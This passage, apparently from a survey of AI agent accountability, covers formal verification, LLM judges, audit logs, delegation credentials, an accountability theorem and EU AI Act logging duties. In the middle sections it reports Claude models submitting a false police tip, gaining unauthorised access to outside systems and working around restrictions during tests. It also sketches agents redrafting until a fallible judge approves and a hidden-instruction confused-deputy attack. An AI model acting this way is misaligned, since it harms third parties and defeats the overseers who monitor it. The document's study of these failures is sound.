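The guarantee may be a probability. Suppose the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. An AI that provably meets its specification in the model over n steps then meets it in the real world with a probability of at least

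(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Guaranteeing 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001, so an agent that works for days needs an extremely accurate model.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harmful" is difficult to specify. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice requires a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on facts about the listener. A rule against advice the chatbot believes is harmful requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases. Learning the rule from human choices doesn't fully solve the problem, because many sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

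For some physical systems, a better answer is to specify the whole system rather than each part. Engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though they can't write down what makes an image show one. They can also choose a rule that is stricter than safety requires. The paper cites bridges as a precedent for modelling. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and later theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

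### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

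Both aims have changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says the agency dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, moved the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

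ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's backing at £59 million and lists cybersecurity as open for funding. The programme is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. ARIA chose cybersecurity partly because results come quickly. The rules in this field are also comparatively easy to write.

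Proofs have become much easier to produce. In a 2024 discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems. But a mathematician usually starts with a precise statement to prove, and the firm has no such statement for confidentiality. A prover could also prove a faulty version of P-7 as easily as the correct one. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof scales up, so the programme also funds tools to help people write and inspect them. Somebody must also decide which risks are acceptable, and Ammann wants the people affected to take part in that decision.

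### Harm without an agreed model

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that a proof applies to a system of symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the Perseverance Mars lander fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

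Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus affects people, researchers would need to simulate a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a good model, researchers would need data about the body's starting state. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also considers proofs about such biological effects far beyond current science. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for AI safety work.

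Misinformation is a different problem, because a better simulation would not settle what counts as misinformation. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. A chatbot's developer also can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech. The rule against disclosing confidential information has the same difficulty, because even a perfect simulation of the recipient's office would not give the firm an agreed definition of a disclosure.

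Even effects on other software can be impossible to specify. One participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay accepts that a programmer can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But the programmer may have no way to state, let alone prove, that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, because the specification would have to describe everything the program might affect.

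Later work on world models supports part of this criticism. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey that cites 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to use. Errors in its observations, memory or evaluation of outcomes can also lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates.

### How defenders reply

A comment published with Dickson's essay objects that it criticises a broader proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences, without simulating their effects on a body. The objection is fair, but the list uses a sequence's structure as a stand-in for the harm it could do, so a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed would pass. Dickson also reads the proposal's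 defenders as promising failure rates of effectively zero, although their definition allows a bound on the probability of failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the wider objection by arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Where people are too complex to predict, the model can allow for a range of possible behaviour, and the proof must hold for all of it. In the email case, the model might avoid predicting the recipient by assuming that they could forward anything to anyone. But the resulting rule would forbid many useful emails, and the firm would still have to define what counts as confidential.

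Omohundro replies that engineers should design systems to be provably safe instead of trying to verify existing ones. Omohundro also argues that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience. Another participant answers that nobody could derive the details of how water freezes from fundamental theory without consulting experiments. Even if Omohundro is right about physics, engineers cannot get a definition of harm from it. The reply is more persuasive for Omohundro's narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, where engineers can specify that a device must not leak its keys.

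Some researchers hope that agents can learn models that are easier to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version together, with a measurable error between them. An auditor could use that error to judge how far to trust the simpler model's predictions, but people would still have to decide which predicted outcomes are acceptable.

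Dickson adds that buyers can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann accepts that a proof needs evidence linking it to the actual system and lists this among the programme's open problems.

### Turning written policies into rules

Most firms already have policies in ordinary language, and a language model can translate them into rules. Xiao and colleagues describe two such systems. VeriGuard uses a language model to write policy code, then formally verifies the code before use. ShieldAgent turns policy documents into networks of rules with probabilities attached, so its verdicts are probabilistic.

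Verification can show that the code does not match the formal rule, but not that the rule misrepresents the policy. The table gives invented examples of how the policy "a person approves every external email" could be mistranslated into a formal rule.

| Translation | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains an approval for the email | Loses the order of events | Accepts an approval given after sending |
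| "External" means any address on the client list | Too narrow | Misses an email to a journalist |
| "External" means any address outside the main domain | Too broad | Blocks an email to the firm's own subsidiary |
| The rule covers approval of the message text only | Leaves out attachments | Lets the agent add an unseen file |

Similar errors appear in published tests, as when VIGIL's language model left the word "bulk" out of a rule. VIGIL's error counts combine translation errors with errors in reading the runs, so they do not measure the accuracy of translation alone.

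Concrete cases can help people find such mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate situations in which two candidate specifications give different answers. A manager may struggle to review a temporal formula but can easily decide whether an approval at 14:07 should count for an email sent at 14:06. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends that the business owner approve the contract and that engineers write test scenarios for each rule. Otherwise, a coding assistant working from a prose policy fills each gap with its own default, which nobody reviews until it causes a failure.

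### Language models as judges

A firm can also leave the semantic rule in plain language and have a second model judge each email. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* combines such judgments with code checks, and a run passes only if it satisfies both. The judge can return "indeterminate", which counts as a failure for safety rules.

The judge can even form part of a logical rule:

□( send(f, r) ⇒ not confidential(f, r) )

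The rule's logic is exact, but whether a file counts as "confidential" depends on how the judge classifies it. A proof that the gateway enforces this rule would show that the firm never sends a file the judge classifies as confidential, but the firm could still send a confidential file that the judge misclassified.

Using a judge also makes verdicts harder to reproduce. Xiao and colleagues note that model judges can give different verdicts on the same run, particularly about safety. The firm should therefore log the judge's version, instructions, input text and answer. An auditor could then establish what verdict the judge gave, but would have to assess separately whether it was right.

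The usual test compares the judge's verdicts with those of people who know the policy, but the percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. If two emails in 100 disclose something confidential, a judge that approves every email agrees with a perfect human reviewer 98% of the time and catches neither disclosure. Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance and would be 0 for this judge. Bhardwaj promised a comparison of this kind for the contract experiments but did not publish it.

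In Li and colleagues' test of VIGIL, the model judge agreed with the benchmark's labels on 123 of 152 runs (81%, κ of about 0.61). Those labels concerned agents' actions, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well a judge would agree with people about confidentiality. People may also disagree with one another, so a firm should measure their agreement before it sets a target for the judge.

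A judge's errors are more serious when the agent can redraft. Suppose the judge misses a third of disclosures, as it missed a third of violations in that test, and its errors on different drafts are independent. If the agent writes three drafts that all disclose the same secret, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Limiting the number of retries would help, as would having a person review an email after its first rejection.

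### Which rules are within reach

| Kind of rule | Example | What a machine can establish today |
|---|---|---|
| Order, identity and quantity | Approval before sending, or at most 50 emails a day | Whether an action complied, given trustworthy records |
| Behaviour of well-defined software | No access without valid credentials | A proof, under stated assumptions about the attacker |
| Physical behaviour in a narrow setting | A drone stays within a permitted area | A proof or probability bound that is only as good as the physical model |
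| Meaning | An email discloses nothing confidential | Whether it satisfies a stand-in, or a model's fallible judgment |
| Open-ended effects | An agent never causes harm | No general guarantee, for lack of an agreed specification |

A firm can sometimes move a rule into an easier class by changing what the agent may do. If an agent that writes to one client can read only that client's documents, it can't reveal another client's secrets from the firm's files. Xiao and colleagues also cite systems that track data through a run to prevent leaks. The gateway could do this by giving each new file the strictest label of anything the agent had already read. The dairy summary would then be labelled "confidential", and the gateway would block it. It would also block a note containing only the dairy's opening hours if the agent had read something confidential first, because the label doesn't depend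 on what the note reveals.

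## Does technical evidence make anyone answerable?

Suppose every technical method works in the email case. The log is intact, the mail gateway's record agrees with it, and a verified program enforces P-7. The client, who holds the checkpoint e913, asks to see the entries for the email, and the firm refuses. The client could use the checkpoint to detect a doctored log, but needs a contract, a regulator or a court to oblige the firm to produce any log at all.

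### The institutional case

In Bovens's terms, even flawless technical evidence makes a firm answerable only if a forum, such as a court or a regulator, can demand it, has the time and skill to understand it, and can impose consequences.

Ananny and Crawford make a similar argument about transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). If nobody has the power to act on what a company discloses, the company can carry on as before. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information themselves.

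Auditors often have too little access to judge a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between querying a model, inspecting its weights and internal calculations, and seeing information about how the developer built, tested and deployed it. An auditor who could only send test instructions to the firm's agent might learn how it tends to behave, but could not find out who approved grant 88. A company that gives access voluntarily can also withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

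The technical researchers reply that no institution can judge without evidence. A court can order the firm to hand over its records, but it can't obtain a record of an approval that the firm didn't log last March. Neither side denies that accountability needs both evidence and a forum, but they disagree about which is more often missing.

### A false police tip

In one case from 2026, the evidence existed for more than two months before anyone acted on it. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the tip form as if it might have information about a murder listed on the site.

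Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports, citing the local broadcaster 6abc, that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. This date is less well established than the others. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about the tip, which the website had marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They then found it in the website's records.

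Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident later, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator.

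| Incident | Record | When someone found the incident in it | What prompted the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access, January 2026 | Anthropic's transcript | August | Preparing transcripts for METR |
| False tip, 18 July 2026 | Anthropic's test log | 28 September, according to Novaknown | Not stated |
| False tip, 18 July 2026 | The police website's tip records | On or after 7 October | Notice from Anthropic |

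Two separate organisations held records of the false tip, as critics of self-written logs recommend, but this made no difference for 72 days because nobody had noticed either record. The January incident also supports the institutional view, since it was discovered when the company had to prepare its records for an outsider. Both discoveries still depended on stored logs. Without Anthropic's log, the police would have had only an unexplained entry among their spam.

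Finding someone to read the records is difficult. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years. The search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity, but its reliability depends on how often the first scan and Claude miss incidents.

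Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House, and that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It does not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot check the claim about impact for most of the cases. They can check more of the Philadelphia case because the police issued a statement.

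Anthropic explained itself to some of those affected. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), a report on the police news site Officer, says that Anthropic representatives met police officials. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations and began changing its training. Anthropic chose these measures itself, and Fortune mentions no penalty.

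### Responsibility along a chain

An agent's action usually involves several parties. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in five layers of authority: the user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any agents it delegates to, and the tools that carry out the action. In the email case, J. Marsh made the request, the firm configured the agent, the agent wrote the email and the mail tool sent it. The suppliers of the model and the harness gave the agent no authority over the firm's documents, but a fault in their products could still have caused a breach.

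Surapani and colleagues distinguish the path of authority from the path of information. Suppose a document in the folder contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to a stranger. The path of authority leads from Marsh through the agent to the mail tool, and every login along it is valid. The path of information leads back to whoever wrote the document. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its authority for someone who has no right to it. An auditor who followed only the path of authority might wrongly blame Marsh.

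Even a perfect trace does not settle who is answerable. If the mail tool attached the wrong file, the tool's supplier was at fault, but the client's contract is with the firm. The firm would usually have to answer to the client first and then try to recover its losses from the supplier, whose contract might limit its liability. The trace would matter most in the dispute with the supplier.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to record delegation before the agent acts. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for logging in and granting access, with three linked digital credentials:

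1. A user credential identifies the person.
2. An agent credential identifies the agent and describes its properties.
3. A delegation credential states that this person has authorised this agent, for what purposes and until when.

A service that receives the agent's request can check the credentials and refuse anything outside the stated limits. If the service accepts the request and keeps a record, the user will find it hard to deny having authorised the agent. Permissions written in ordinary language still have to be translated into precise access rules, which can introduce errors.

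Delegation credentials are only a partial answer because they show what the user permitted, and a permitted action can still be harmful. If Marsh had authorised the agent to email the client, the credentials would be valid even for an email that disclosed a supplier's secrets. Credentials would also have done little about the false police tip unless the website had required them from every visitor, which could deter witnesses who want to stay anonymous. Surapani and colleagues want every important action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all of this from end to end.

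### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that once agents are autonomous enough, no arrangement can assign responsibility properly. Their theorem concerns groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. For every type of outcome, each member of the group gets a share of the responsibility, subject to four conditions:

- **Causation:** a member can have a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
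- **Foresight:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability that the member could have given the outcome, based on its own action and what it knew.
- **Substance:** at least one member's share must reach a fixed minimum.
- **Full allocation:** the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that contains both people and AI agents, such as when a physician reviews a model's recommendations and feeds corrections back into the system. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure two kinds of autonomy for each agent on a scale from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the agent's beliefs, measured as information, that cannot be inferred from the supervisor's own beliefs. The product of the two is the agent's compound autonomy, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of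 any agent in a loop with people.

For the smallest such loop, with n members, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so the causation condition rules out a share for anyone else.
2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each prediction depends on an AI agent whose behaviour is partly hidden.
3. The foresight condition therefore limits the total of all the shares to n(1 − Λ).
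4. Full allocation requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/n

This threshold, the Accountability Horizon, is about 0.667 for a loop of three. In the paper's invented example of a trading firm, Λ is 0.621, so the shares can total up to 3 × (1 − 0.621) = 1.137 and all of the responsibility can be allocated. If Λ rises to 0.70, the limit falls to 0.90 and a tenth of the responsibility cannot be allocated to anyone.

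The proof assumes that each AI agent mixes a policy aligned with its supervisor and an autonomous one, although a weaker condition on information can replace this assumption. It also assumes that members can foresee all the outcomes they influence and no others, and that the feedback settles into a single stable state. Tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups agreed with the theorem, but they calculated the unassigned share from the theorem's own formula, so agreement was almost guaranteed. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the tests show only internal consistency and that nobody has yet measured the autonomy values in real deployments.

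Step 2 has a gap. High autonomy may limit what a member can learn about an outcome, but some outcomes are predictable without special knowledge. If a trading loop loses money on 95% of days, everyone in it can put the chance of a loss at about 95%, however autonomous the agents are. A bound in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary frequency, but the bound in the theorem leaves it out.

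The foresight condition causes a problem for rare harms even without AI. Suppose a drunk driver, acting alone, has a 1% chance of hitting somebody and does so. The driver's share of responsibility cannot exceed 1%, and nobody else can bear the other 99%. A court could still hold the driver fully responsible, because legal responsibility generally depends on whether a harm was a foreseeable risk, not on whether it was likely. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming that the contributors' foresight values add up to at least 1. The impossibility therefore depends more on their definition of foresight than on the agents' autonomy.

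The model also fits real organisations poorly. An employer generally answers for what its employees do at work, and several wrongdoers may each owe a victim the full amount of the damage. When an outcome depends only on the loop, the model assigns shares of responsibility to the AI agents in it but none to the company that chose the agents and set their permissions. In the paper's hospital example, the loop consists of a physician and two AI models. If all three had equal foresight, the paper's method would assign two-thirds of the responsibility to the AI models, which cannot pay damages.

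Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals. They also say that audits and transparency cannot remove the impossibility while autonomy stays fixed. In their model, however, helping a supervisor understand an agent reduces the agent's epistemic autonomy, so good records could bring a group back below the threshold.

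Their design advice is useful even without the theorem. They recommend that agents not observe and adapt to their reviewers' responses within the same decision. In the email case, an agent that redrafts until the manager approves forms a loop with the manager, and both may have shaped the final text. An auditor would need the rejected drafts and the manager's responses to work out how that text was produced.

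### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act gives regulators some of the powers they would need under the institutional view, but its logging duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. They would usually not cover an agent that only emails summaries of documents.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation |
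| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and normally for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for a similar period, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and report serious incidents |

An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

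The articles contain little about log integrity and do not mention hash chains, signatures or checkpoints held by outsiders. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by unauthorised third parties, but a provider that edits its own log is not a third party. The Act relies more on penalties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the duties of providers and deployers, and separate fines for giving misleading information to the authorities. A regulator would still need a way to discover that a log was false.

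The required content is also vague. Article 12 lists specific minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, technical standards may supply the detail. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If the European Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A draft does not create this presumption, and neither would ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems, unless Europe adopted it and the Commission listed it.

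Standards for agent identity could help a service establish which agent made a request, but not whether the request was justified. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on identifying and authorising AI agents. At the IETF, the WIMSE working group is developing ways for programs to prove their identity to one another across systems.

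Access to the logs depends on who is asking. Under Article 21, an authority that gives reasons can demand a high-risk system's logs from the provider. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, including the role the AI system played, but not to the logs. They may have to rely on a regulator, a court or data protection law to obtain those.

The minimum retention period can also be too short. A company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost the record of Anthropic's January incident before August, when preparations for METR's review revealed the incident.
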